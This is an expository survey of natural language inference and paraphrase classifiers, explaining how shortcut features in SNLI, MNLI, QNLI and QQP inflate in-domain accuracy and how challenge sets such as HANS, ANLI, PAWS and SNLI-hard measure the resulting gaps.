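# Challenge sets for inference and paraphrase classifiers: how far high in-domain accuracy carries over to HANS, ANLI, PAWS and SNLI-hard

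## The two tasks, their training sets and how a gap is measured

In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is neutral. In paraphrase identification, it decides whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. Since 2015 researchers have trained neural classifiers for both tasks on sets of several hundred thousand labelled pairs, and on some of these sets the best classifiers label more than nine in ten held-out pairs correctly. The same classifiers can do much worse, sometimes worse than guessing, on pairs that researchers wrote or selected because they suspected a weakness. How well accuracy on held-out pairs predicts accuracy on these harder pairs matters in practice, because people consider using a classifier only if it does well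 on held-out pairs.

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their annotators instructions with one example of each NLI label. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which may or may not be true of the scene. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

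That contradiction holds only if both sentences describe the same dogs. Bowman and colleagues discuss a harder pair, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic ..." The sentences contradict each other if there is one boat, but the label is neutral if there may be two. They dealt with this by tying both sentences of a pair to a single scene. This helps a good deal, but it makes the labels partly a convention, and a classifier learns the convention of its training set.

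Two questions from the question-and-answer website Quora are paraphrases if one asks for "the most populous state in the USA" and the other asks which American state "has the most people". *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) gives an example of a pair that are not paraphrases. Flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York are described with the same words, but they go in opposite directions.

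### Four training sets

Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford NLI corpus, SNLI, from photo captions. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read a caption, without the photo, and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Writing sentences to fit given labels keeps the three classes equal in size, but it also lets the workers' writing habits into the data. If workers tend to use "not" when writing false sentences, the word alone starts to predict contradiction. For about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole development and test sets, four more workers each chose a label. A pair kept a label if at least three of the five votes agreed, counting the original label as one vote. At least three votes agreed for 98% of the pairs checked, and all five agreed for 58%.

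Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure with more varied text. Their corpus, MNLI (multi-genre), takes its premises from ten sources of written and spoken American English, including telephone calls, government documents, travel guides and fiction. The training data cover only five of these genres. Half of the test data, called "matched", comes from the same five genres, and the other half, called "mismatched", comes from the remaining five.

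Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built QNLI for *GLUE*, a benchmark of nine language tasks, by converting SQuAD, an older set of questions that annotators had written about Wikipedia paragraphs. They paired each question with each sentence of its paragraph and removed pairs with little word overlap. The task is to say whether the sentence contains the answer. This is inference only in a loose sense, because a question is not a claim that can be true or false. The first release also had a flaw that let a model solve an easier problem than the intended one, and Wang and colleagues replaced that release.

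The Quora Question Pairs (QQP) dataset comes from Quora, which wants one page per question, however people phrase it. The first sample held far more duplicates than non-duplicates, so Quora added non-duplicate pairs, some of them "related questions" on the same topic. Quora warned that the resulting dataset does not represent the questions people ask on its site. *Quora Question Pair Analysis*, a public notebook on the data, describes the labels as subjective and noisy and attributes them to human experts.

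| Set | Training pairs | Text | Where the label comes from | Classes | Share of most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,152 | photo captions | a worker wrote the hypothesis to fit it | 3 | 34.3% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | ten genres, five of them in training | a worker wrote the hypothesis to fit it | 3 | 36.5% matched, 35.6% mismatched |
| QNLI | about 105,000 | Wikipedia sentences and questions on them | whether the sentence holds the answer | 2 | about 50% |
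| QQP | about 364,000 | questions from Quora | people judged finished pairs | 2 | 63% |

Most of the classifiers discussed here start as a pretrained language model, a network that has already learned from a large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning means training that network further on the labelled pairs of one task. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual method. A program joins the two sentences into one sequence, with a special marker in front and a separator between them. The network turns the front marker into a vector of H numbers that depends on both sentences. A new layer of K × H weights maps this vector to K scores, one per label, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts all the weights, including the pretrained ones, to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label.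 In the smaller BERT model H is 768, so a three-class NLI classifier adds 2,304 weights to about 110 million.

Fine-tuning takes little compute. Devlin and colleagues went through the data three times in batches of 32 pairs, tried four learning rates, and kept the one that did best on the development set. Each result takes at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. The procedure doesn't specify which properties of the sentences the network should use, so it can use any feature that lowers the loss. The development set used to choose the learning rate comes from the same source as the training pairs.

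### Why a random test split hides a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the example of "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the judge". A classifier could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its own words. Only the second method, the shortcut, fails when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but does not entail the same hypothesis. A pair on which the shortcut gives the wrong label is called a counterexample.

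McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. A classifier that follows the rule wherever it applies will be right on 89% of those pairs, and its 261 errors make up 0.07% of the training set. A test set split off at random has the same proportions, apart from sampling noise, so about seven of 10,000 test pairs will be counterexamples. A classifier that gets all of them wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) report a higher count of 727 counterexamples in MNLI, but that is still fewer than twenty in a test set of 10,000.

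If a shortcut applies to a share p of the pairs and gives the right label on a share q of those, relying on it lowers accuracy by p(1 − q). Both p and q are nearly the same in the training split and in a random test split. A shortcut worth learning has a q close to 1 in training, so the loss in testing is too small to notice. The loss is also small in QQP. According to Zhang and colleagues, only about 1,000 of its 400,000 pairs consist of two questions with identical words, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so ignoring word order altogether would hardly change the test score.

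The in-domain score is still a fair estimate of accuracy on further pairs from the same process. In the standard procedure, as Potts describes it in *Analysis methods in NLP*, researchers draw data from a single process, divide them, develop on one part and test once on the other. The problem starts with the last step, when they report the result as an estimate of how well the system generalises without specifying what it generalises to.

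### Challenge sets and out-of-domain tests

One remedy is to test on text from a different source. The mismatched half of MNLI is an out-of-domain test because its genres are absent from training, but nobody selected its pairs for difficulty. Accuracy drops only slightly on it. The larger BERT model scores 86.7% on the matched half and 85.9% on the mismatched half, and ESIM, a strong recurrent network from before BERT, scores 72.3% and 72.1%. Accuracy fell further, to 60.7%, when Williams and colleagues tested the MNLI-trained ESIM on SNLI's captions.

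Examples from new genres can still allow the same shortcuts if they are collected by the same method. Workers wrote the mismatched hypotheses under much the same instructions, and McCoy and colleagues suspect that any NLI set made this way will contain few counterexamples to those shortcuts. To build a challenge set, researchers ask what a classifier might have learned in place of the task, then collect cases where that would give the wrong answer. This raises the share of counterexamples from a fraction of a percent of the test to half or more.

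Classifiers score very differently on the two kinds of test. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models on common training sets and tested them on the other sets that published papers had paired with those training sets. In 14 of the pairings, at least one model had over 90% in-domain accuracy and lost no more than three points out of domain. Every test on which accuracy fell below 44% was a challenge set. Many papers correctly call both kinds "out-of-distribution", but the shared label obscures the difference between them. A low score on a challenge set does not mean that the classifier will fail on an ordinary new genre.

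### The gap and the error ratio

Write A_in for a model's in-domain accuracy and A_ch for the same model's accuracy on a challenge set. The gap is

G = A_in − A_ch,

in percentage points. This matches the "performance gap" of Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), whose definition Potts reproduces. A second measure compares mistakes:

R = (1 − A_ch) / (1 − A_in),

the error ratio, which gives the factor by which the error rate grows.

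On SNLI-hard, a difficult subset of SNLI's test pairs, the best result that Gupta and colleagues report among models with at least 85% in-domain accuracy is 85.5%, from a model that reaches 92.1% in-domain. The gap is 6.6 points, and the error rate rises from 7.9% to 14.5%, so R is about 1.8. The same gap in a model that starts at 70% would raise its error rate from 30% to 36.6%, a factor of only 1.2. R is often more useful than the gap for anyone who has to deal with the mistakes. It becomes unstable when A_in is very high, because a few wrongly labelled test pairs can then double or halve its denominator, the in-domain error rate.

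Small test sets make both numbers less precise. The Quora part of PAWS, the word-scrambled paraphrase set by Zhang and colleagues, has 677 evaluation pairs. At an accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of almost four percentage points either way.

### What 50% means

Accuracy is usually compared with the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most frequent label. On a three-class set with equal classes this is 33.3%, so a classifier that scores 50% has learned something, though not much. The baseline rises to 50% on a two-class set with equal classes, where a classifier with that score may have learned nothing that helps with the test. HANS, the set by McCoy and colleagues, has equal numbers of entailments and non-entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" gets half of it right.

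The baseline also changes when the classes are unequal. Only 31.3% of the pairs in the Quora part of PAWS are paraphrases, so always answering "no" scores about 69% and always answering "yes" about 31%. BERT fine-tuned on QQP scores over 90% on QQP but 33% on these pairs, which is far below the majority baseline and very close to the score for always answering "yes". Random guessing would score about 50%, so an accuracy this low suggests that the model consistently applies a wrong rule.

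The number of classes can also distort the gap. MNLI has separate neutral and contradiction labels, but HANS merges them into "non-entailment" because its creators found the distinction unclear for many of their pairs. A model that confuses the two loses accuracy on MNLI but not on HANS, so subtracting one score from the other somewhat understates the drop. A like-for-like comparison would merge the labels on MNLI too, but merging also raises the majority baseline, from 34% to 66% on SNLI.

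### The main challenge sets

Eight sets recur in work on these classifiers:

- SNLI-hard keeps the SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier, one that never receives the premise, gets wrong.
- SNLI CAD (counterfactually augmented data) consists of SNLI pairs that people edited slightly so that the label changes.
- Breaking NLI takes sentences from SNLI and swaps a single word, such as "wine" for "champagne".
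- The NLI Stress Test adds distracting phrases or spelling errors to MNLI pairs, and includes separate pairs on antonyms and numbers.
- HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) fills sentence templates so that the hypothesis always reuses the words of the premise.
- The GLUE diagnostic set has 1,100 examples that experts made by editing real sentences, with tags for the grammar, logic or knowledge involved.
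- PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) pairs sentences that share nearly all their words, in a different order, and may or may not mean the same.
- ANLI (Adversarial NLI) collects, over three rounds, hypotheses that people wrote to make a current model fail.

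## Which challenge sets are still hard for accurate models

Researchers published these eight sets between 2018 and 2020 and tested the models of that time on them. BERT's low scores may be a poor guide to how current classifiers perform. To check this, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned newer and much larger models on the usual training sets and ran the same tests. The results differ widely between sets. The best model gets 98% on Breaking NLI and just under 50% on the last round of ANLI.

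### How the re-test worked

Gupta and colleagues used keyword searches to collect 177 papers, dated 2020 to 2022, from conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They recorded which test sets each paper paired with which training set. Thirteen training sets, including SNLI, MNLI, QNLI and QQP, appeared in at least four papers that reported an out-of-domain or challenge test. These thirteen gave 101 pairings across six types of task. Because the selection depends on what researchers used in those years, it would miss a difficult set that few of them used.

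They then fine-tuned 19 models from five families. RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 are encoders, built much like BERT, with 124 to 435 million weights. GPT-2 and OPT process text from left to right and range from 124 million to 13 billion weights. T5 outputs its label as text and comes in five sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion weights. The largest, T5-11B, has about a hundred times as many weights as the smaller BERT model.

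For each model they tried six learning rates for 1,000 steps, kept the one with the lowest training loss, and then trained for three passes through the data. They trained 16 models with three random seeds each and averaged the results. The other three models were too large for a single graphics processor, so they trained those once, making 51 runs per task. They never used a challenge set to choose a setting, so the results show what ordinary fine-tuning achieves.

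For the challenge sets, Gupta and colleagues considered only models with at least 85% in-domain accuracy, which they regard as candidates for deployment. Even the smallest T5 (88.4%) and the smallest OPT (86.2%) reach this threshold on SNLI. It is harder to reach on MNLI, where the smallest GPT-2 scores 81.7%. The smaller BERT model would also have just missed it, since its MNLI accuracy is 84.6% in the figures compiled in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026). For every challenge set, Gupta and colleagues report the highest accuracy that any qualifying model reached and the gap for that model.

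### The best result on each set

In the table, adding the gap to the challenge accuracy gives the model's in-domain accuracy, and the error ratio can be calculated from those two accuracies. The table includes two sets not described earlier. MNLI-hard is the part of MNLI that remains after applying the filter that produced SNLI-hard. Adversarial SQuAD tests QNLI classifiers with distracting sentences that Jia and Liang (2017) added to SQuAD paragraphs. Gupta and colleagues paired each sentence with its question, and the correct label is that the sentence does not contain the answer. Their appendix lists the model with the smallest gap on this test, which may not be the most accurate model.

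| Challenge set | Trained on | In-domain accuracy (%) | Best challenge accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | SNLI | 92.1 | 66.0 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| ANLI, round 2 | SNLI | 92.1 | 53.5 | 38.6 | 5.9 |
| ANLI, round 3 | SNLI | 92.1 | 49.6 | 42.5 | 6.4 |
| PAWS, Quora part | QQP | 93.1 | 50.9 | 42.2 | 7.1 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | QNLI | 94.4 | 79.7 | 14.7 | 3.6 |
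| SNLI CAD | SNLI | 92.1 | 82.9 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| SNLI-hard | SNLI | 92.1 | 85.5 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| MNLI-hard, matched | MNLI | 91.5 | 88.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Breaking NLI | SNLI or MNLI | 91.2 | 97.9 | none (−6.7) | 0.2 |
| HANS, by part | SNLI | about 92 | 70.3 to 98.9 | 21.9 to −6.8 | 3.8 to 0.1 |
| NLI Stress Test, by part | SNLI or MNLI | about 91 | 76.8 to 90.6 | 14.4 to 0.9 | 2.6 to 1.1 |
| GLUE diagnostic set, by tag | SNLI or MNLI | about 91 | 30.0 to 95.0 | 61.5 to −3.5 | 8.2 to 0.6 |

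Breaking NLI and MNLI-hard are close to solved. The best model scores higher on Breaking NLI than on its own in-domain test, and Gupta and colleagues found that models of several families and sizes also score high on it. On MNLI-hard, accuracy is about three points lower than in-domain, which is the margin Gupta and colleagues allow for chance variation when they judge out-of-domain tests.

SNLI-hard, SNLI CAD, adversarial SQuAD and the Stress Test are partly solved. Gupta and colleagues count SNLI-hard and SNLI CAD as still challenging. The best model makes about twice as many errors on these two sets as it does in-domain, but it still labels more than four in five of their pairs correctly. Careful editing by people does not always lower accuracy this much. The researchers who made SNLI CAD also had people edit film reviews to reverse the opinion, and the best sentiment classifier gets 94.5%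 of those right, 2.1 points below its in-domain accuracy.

ANLI and PAWS remain hard. On round 3 of ANLI, an accuracy of 49.6% is only a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score. On the Quora part of PAWS, the best model scores about 18 points higher than BERT but still well below the majority baseline.

Neither HANS nor the GLUE diagnostic set fits into a single group. Accurate models have nearly solved one of the three parts of HANS but get only about 70% on the other two, where guessing gives 50%. The published table also lists 98.9% for HANS as a whole, but this repeats the score on the easiest part and cannot be an overall result. Elsewhere the paper calculates the overall HANS score as the plain average of the three parts, so no qualifying model can exceed 80% overall.

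Which sets count as "partly solved" and which as "hard" does not depend much on the exact cutoff. Apart from the diagnostic set, whose tags cover almost the whole range, no gap in the table falls between 15 and 21 points.

### What the best of 19 models leaves out

Each row shows the model that did best on that test, so a typical model has a larger gap. T5-11B, the 3-billion-weight T5 and the larger DeBERTa-v3 each score best on one of the three parts of HANS, so no single model achieves every score in the column. A developer would need a test for a given kind of hard input to know in advance which of the 19 models will do best on it.

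RoBERTa-base, with 124 million weights, is closer to what many people would use. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) reports that it scores 82.0% on SNLI-hard, 81.7% on the matched half of MNLI-hard and 71.2% on HANS. Gupta and colleagues measured its in-domain accuracy on SNLI at 90.4%, about 8.4 points above its SNLI-hard score. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) gives its in-domain accuracy on MNLI as 87.8%, about six points above its MNLI-hard score and twice the gap of the best model. These gaps combine training runs from different papers, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

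Comparing rows is also risky, because the training sets differ and so does the distance between training and test data. This is clearest in the ANLI rows, where each in-domain accuracy matches that of T5-11B trained on SNLI's photo captions, but the premises in ANLI's first two rounds are passages from Wikipedia. Part of the gap could therefore come from the change of genre, though probably only a small part, since the 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on the same captions loses only 3.3 points on MNLI's mixed genres. But that comparison is inconclusive, because MNLI premises are usually much shorter than ANLI's.

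Unlike the other four families, T5 had already been trained on a mixture of labelled tasks before Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned it. They do not list the tasks, but the mixture probably included MNLI, QNLI and QQP, because all three belong to GLUE, a standard benchmark when T5 appeared. If so, the T5 models listed as trained on SNLI had also been trained on MNLI, and those in the QQP and QNLI rows had already been trained on the same pairs. T5's lead over the other families may then be due as much to extra labels as to size. A model trained on SNLI alone would probably have a larger gap on ANLI. The hard sets are still hard either way, since extra labelled data should have helped T5 and it still did badly on them. Gupta and colleagues also plotted results on round 3 of ANLI for every model above the 85% bar, and none from any family scored well.

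Some of the HANS gap could reflect when people usually stop training. Three passes through the data is standard, but *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), a study of BERT trained on MNLI, reports that going beyond ten passes at the same learning rate significantly improves HANS scores. The largest models, almost certainly including T5-11B, also had only one run each, so many of the best scores have no measured spread. For RoBERTa-base on HANS, Wu and colleagues report a spread of about three points either way.

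### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Gupta and colleagues presented their work in June 2024. Later papers report some further results for fine-tuned classifiers, but mostly for ones whose training data included examples from a challenge set.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested a published RoBERTa-large classifier trained on SNLI, MNLI, ANLI and a set of factual claims paired with evidence. It averages 56.1% accuracy over the three rounds of ANLI. The best results in the re-test average 56.4%, from a model about thirty times as large that was not fine-tuned on ANLI. Neither training on ANLI examples nor using a much larger model made ANLI easy.

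A larger DeBERTa model, DeBERTa-large, does better, scoring 68.1% on ANLI and 79.1% on HANS in one of the comparisons in *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025). ANLI counts as in-domain in that experiment, so the 68.1% shows that ANLI pairs are hard even for a classifier trained on them, but it doesn't measure a drop from in-domain accuracy. HANS was outside the training data, and 79.1% is close to the 80% ceiling that the re-test implies for models trained on SNLI or MNLI.

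Prompted language models, which are not fine-tuned for the task, now score higher on ANLI than any of these classifiers. The best prompted model in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiments gets 77.9%. "Hard" in the table therefore means hard for classifiers fine-tuned on the standard sets.

### What a larger model changes

Larger models usually make fewer errors on challenge sets, but they also make fewer errors in-domain. RoBERTa-base gets 9.6% of ordinary SNLI pairs and 18.0% of SNLI-hard pairs wrong. T5-11B, with about ninety times as many weights, gets 7.9% and 14.5% wrong. Both error rates fall by just under a fifth, so the ratio of hard to ordinary errors barely changes, from 1.9 to 1.8. The gap between them shrinks from 8.4 points to 6.6, but with the ratio so stable, this is little evidence that the larger model relies less on shortcuts. The extra size helps somewhat more on MNLI-hard,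 where the ratio falls from about 1.5 to 1.4.

Besides size, how a model was pretrained evidently matters a good deal. The larger DeBERTa-v3 has only 435 million parameters, but it reaches 92.2% on SNLI, slightly more than T5-11B and almost a point more than the 13-billion-parameter OPT. It also has the best score on one of the two hard parts of HANS.

Tu and colleagues argue that pretrained models did better on challenge sets in their experiments because these models could generalise from the few counterexamples in the training data. Larger models, more pretraining text and longer fine-tuning all strengthened this effect, but none of them was enough when counterexamples were too scarce. The results on PAWS fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues report that QQP has only about 200 pairs in which two questions share all their words but mean different things. T5-11B has very little to generalise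 from, and it gets about half of the PAWS pairs wrong.

In most of these comparisons, the larger model also had different training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis make a cleaner comparison between two versions of the language model OLMo 3, with 7 and 32 billion weights, trained on the same data. Both answered from a prompt without fine-tuning. The larger version scores only half a point higher on MNLI (89.3% against 88.8%) but about ten points higher on ANLI (61.6% against 51.4%).

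In the same experiment, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the MNLI pairs, and the smaller model kept 68% of its accuracy above chance while the larger one kept 70%. After the same deletion on ANLI, they kept 14% and 19%. A person could not label many of the MNLI pairs without their nouns, so both models must be using other cues that survive the deletion. The larger model is better at ANLI, but it seems to rely on these cues in MNLI as much as the smaller one does.

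Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on some groups of examples within a single dataset. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports average accuracy and accuracy on each model's worst group for several datasets, including MNLI. Average accuracy rose steadily with model size, but worst-group accuracy scaled very differently. Gupta and colleagues found that larger QQP classifiers generally did better on simple behavioural tests, but the gains levelled off.

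Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, are more optimistic. They gave nine prompted models 100 examples from each of six datasets, none of them an NLI set, and presented every example in 24 ways. The versions varied the wording, the solved examples in the prompt, random additions to the prompt and how much randomness the model used in answering. A model counted as robust on an example if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Task accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this measure, and they conclude that robustness develops on its own once a model masters a task.

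This does not contradict the results on ANLI and PAWS, because all 24 versions have the same correct answer. A model can answer one question consistently and still follow a rule that fails on a different question. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues restrict their claim to light changes that preserve meaning. If the claim also covered challenge sets, a classifier with 92% on SNLI and 50% on round 3 of ANLI would refute it. Even for light changes, a larger model can be more consistent than a smaller one with nearly the same accuracy. Two versions of the open model gpt-oss, with 20 and 120 billion weights, are one point apart in accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger one answers consistently on 78% of the examples and the smaller one on 56%.

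## Tests made by filtering or editing existing examples: SNLI-hard, SNLI CAD, Breaking NLI and the Stress Test

SNLI-hard and MNLI-hard contain only the difficult pairs from existing test sets. SNLI CAD, Breaking NLI and the Stress Test contain edited versions of existing sentences. Both kinds of test keep the subject matter and most of the wording of the original data, so a drop in accuracy is unlikely to come from unfamiliar topics, as it might on ANLI's Wikipedia passages.

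### What a hypothesis gives away

The workers who wrote hypotheses for SNLI and MNLI knew the label before they wrote the sentence. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested how well the label could be predicted from the hypothesis alone. They trained a classifier with fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as a collection of single words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched half and 52.3% on the mismatched half, against baselines of about 35%. Two other kinds of hypothesis-only classifier gave similar results. In parallel work, Poliak and colleagues (2018) found similar biases in several NLI datasets.

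The correct label for a hypothesis depends on its premise. "There are animals outdoors" follows from a premise about dogs in a field but contradicts one about a cat asleep in a kitchen. If a classifier sees only the hypothesis, any accuracy above the baseline must come from patterns in how people produced the data.

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each class in the training set:

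PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) · p(class)) ].

The fraction is the share of the class among hypotheses with that word, divided by the share of the class overall, so it equals 1 if the word and the class are unrelated. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, report that 84% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" in their portion of SNLI are contradictions. About a third of all SNLI hypotheses are contradictions, so the fraction for "sleeping" is about 2.5.

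The top words in each list suggest that workers used shortcuts to write sentences for each label. For an entailment, they replaced specific words with more general ones, so "dog" became "animal", "guitar" became "instrument" and an exact number became "at least" or "some". For a neutral sentence, they added a plausible detail that the premise leaves open, using words such as "tall", "sad", "favorite" or "because". For a contradiction, they used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity in a photo. The word "cat" also signals contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many captions describe dogs.

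Some of these habits may come from the instructions. Bowman and colleagues gave their workers an example in which the entailed sentence mentioned "animals outdoors" and the neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five strongest entailment words in SNLI, and purpose clauses are a sign of neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers.

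Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written many entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words found in it, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

No single cue explains much of the classifier's 67% accuracy. The five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI each occur in at most 3.2% of the contradictions. The classifier relies on many cues that each contribute a little, so deleting a short list of suspicious words would not clean the data.

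### How the filter produces SNLI-hard

To build SNLI-hard, Gururangan and colleagues trained the hypothesis-only classifier on the training hypotheses and ran it on the test hypotheses. They called the pairs it classified correctly "easy" and the rest "hard". SNLI-hard consists of the hard pairs, with their original labels. The same procedure on MNLI gives MNLI-hard.

One SNLI premise reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." A worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" as the contradiction. Because "not" suggests contradiction even without the premise, a hypothesis-only classifier would probably label this pair correctly, and the filter would remove it. Suppose the worker had instead been asked for an entailment and had written "The woman is not alone." The premise supports this, since she is talking to two men, but the classifier would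 probably predict contradiction because of "not", and the pair would stay in the hard set. An NLI model that had learned to associate "not" with contradiction would also get it wrong, even though its input includes the premise.

Gururangan and colleagues then retrained three of the strongest NLI models of the time, all of which take both sentences as input, and tested them on the full, hard and easy sets. DAM compares the words of the two sentences using attention, ESIM is the recurrent network mentioned earlier, and DIIN builds a dense grid of interactions between the words.

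| Model | SNLI full (%) | SNLI hard (%) | SNLI easy (%) | MNLI matched full (%) | MNLI matched hard (%) | MNLI matched easy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 69.4 | 92.4 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 85.3 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 71.3 | 92.6 | 74.1 | 59.3 | 86.2 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 72.7 | 93.4 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 87.6 |

All three models do far better than chance on the hard pairs, so they use the premise to some extent. But on SNLI their error rate is about four times as high on hard pairs as on easy ones.

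### Why the usual gap understates the contrast

SNLI-hard is part of the SNLI test set, which makes the gap as defined earlier misleading here. In-domain accuracy already includes the hard pairs, so subtracting hard-set accuracy from it compares the hard pairs with a mixture of hard and easy ones. If h is the share of hard pairs, then

A_in = h · A_hard + (1 − h) · A_easy,

and therefore

A_easy − A_hard = G / (1 − h).

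The hypothesis-only classifier got 67.0% of SNLI right, so h should be 33.0%. As a check, solving each row of the table for h gives 33.5% for DAM, 31.9% for ESIM and 33.3% for DIIN, which agrees with a third after allowing for rounding. With h = 0.33, the difference in accuracy between easy and hard pairs is one and a half times the gap.

The best model in the re-test by Gupta and colleagues, T5-11B, scores 92.1% on SNLI and 85.5% on SNLI-hard, a difference of 6.6 points. If both figures refer to the same test split, its accuracy on the easy pairs is (92.1 − 0.33 × 85.5) / 0.67, or about 95.4%, which is 9.9 points higher than on the hard pairs. Its error rate would then be 14.5% on hard pairs, just over three times the 4.6% on easy ones.

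T5-11B makes about 30% fewer errors than DIIN on the easy pairs and 47% fewer on the hard ones. The improvement since 2018 is therefore somewhat larger where the hypothesis alone points to the wrong label. Progress on MNLI-hard has been faster. The figures in each row of the table imply that about 45% of MNLI pairs are hard. If the same share holds for the validation data that Gupta and colleagues used, T5-11B scores about 94% on easy MNLI pairs and 88.4% on hard ones, a difference of 5.5 points, compared with 23.5 for DIIN.

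Shortcuts may not explain the whole contrast because, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, some easy pairs are easy for good reasons. A dog is an animal, for example, and a model that labels such a pair correctly may have made the right inference. Even a model that ignored all of the annotators' writing habits might do a little better on the easy pairs.

The hard set isn't free of hypothesis cues either, because its contents depend on the classifier that did the filtering. Proebsting and Poliak fine-tuned BERT on SNLI hypotheses alone and got 72%, five points more than fastText. Their data are a portion of SNLI, but if the figure carries over to the test set, BERT must label at least 15% of the hard pairs correctly without their premises. (Even if it got every easy pair right, the extra five points would have to come from the 33% that fastText missed.)

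Filtering can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues noted that applying their filter to training data would remove most contradictions containing "no". The word would then occur mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model could learn the opposite rule. They suggest balancing such words across the labels rather than removing examples. The same effect makes SNLI-hard a severe test. The original fastText classifier scores zero on it by construction, and any model that relies on the same words loses more accuracy there than on a set where those words were unrelated to the label.

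### Editing a pair until its label changes

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) built SNLI CAD more laboriously, by having people revise SNLI pairs just enough to change the label. For example, the SNLI instructions pair "Two dogs are running through a field" with "There are animals outdoors." An editor could turn this entailment into a contradiction by changing "outdoors" to "indoors" in the hypothesis, or "field" to "living room" in the premise.

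When an edit to the premise changes the correct label, a hypothesis-only classifier must get at least one of the two versions wrong, because the hypothesis is the same in both and so is the label it gives. An edit to the hypothesis is a less strict test, since the new word may itself carry a cue. Both kinds of edit leave most of the sentence unchanged, so a model has to respond to the one detail that matters.

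In the re-test, the best fine-tuned classifier did slightly worse on SNLI CAD than on SNLI-hard, though the comparison depends on how difficult the editors made their revisions.

Accuracy on revised pairs also doesn't show whether a model labels both versions of a pair correctly. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed a stricter score, consistency, for sets of this kind, which they call contrast sets. Consistency is the share of sets in which the model labels every version correctly. Without the model's individual answers, SNLI CAD accuracy gives only upper and lower bounds on consistency. If a model gets 92.1% of the originals and 82.9% of the revisions right, in line with the best scores in the re-test, it gets both versions right on between 75.0% and 82.9% of the pairs.

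On other tasks, consistency is often much lower than accuracy. Gupta and colleagues prompted Flan-T5-11B, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, on contrast sets for several language tasks. Its accuracy on the original examples was far above its consistency, even though its training data covered all but one of the tasks. Consistency was low on every task except film reviews. They also note that the effort required is a weak reason not to build such sets, because an expert can write about 1,000 examples in a week.

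### Replacing a single word

For Breaking NLI, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took a sentence from SNLI and replaced one word to produce the second sentence of a pair. In the example given earlier, the test counts a person with a glass of champagne as not having a glass of wine, although the two sentences match in every other word. A model that judges by word overlap would label the pair an entailment, but the correct label depends on how the two differing words relate.

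Breaking NLI tests knowledge of word meanings, which a classifier can acquire from sources other than NLI data. SNLI's photo captions may never contrast two particular drinks, but a language model's pretraining text contains many uses of both words. This is probably the main reason fine-tuned models nearly solve Breaking NLI.

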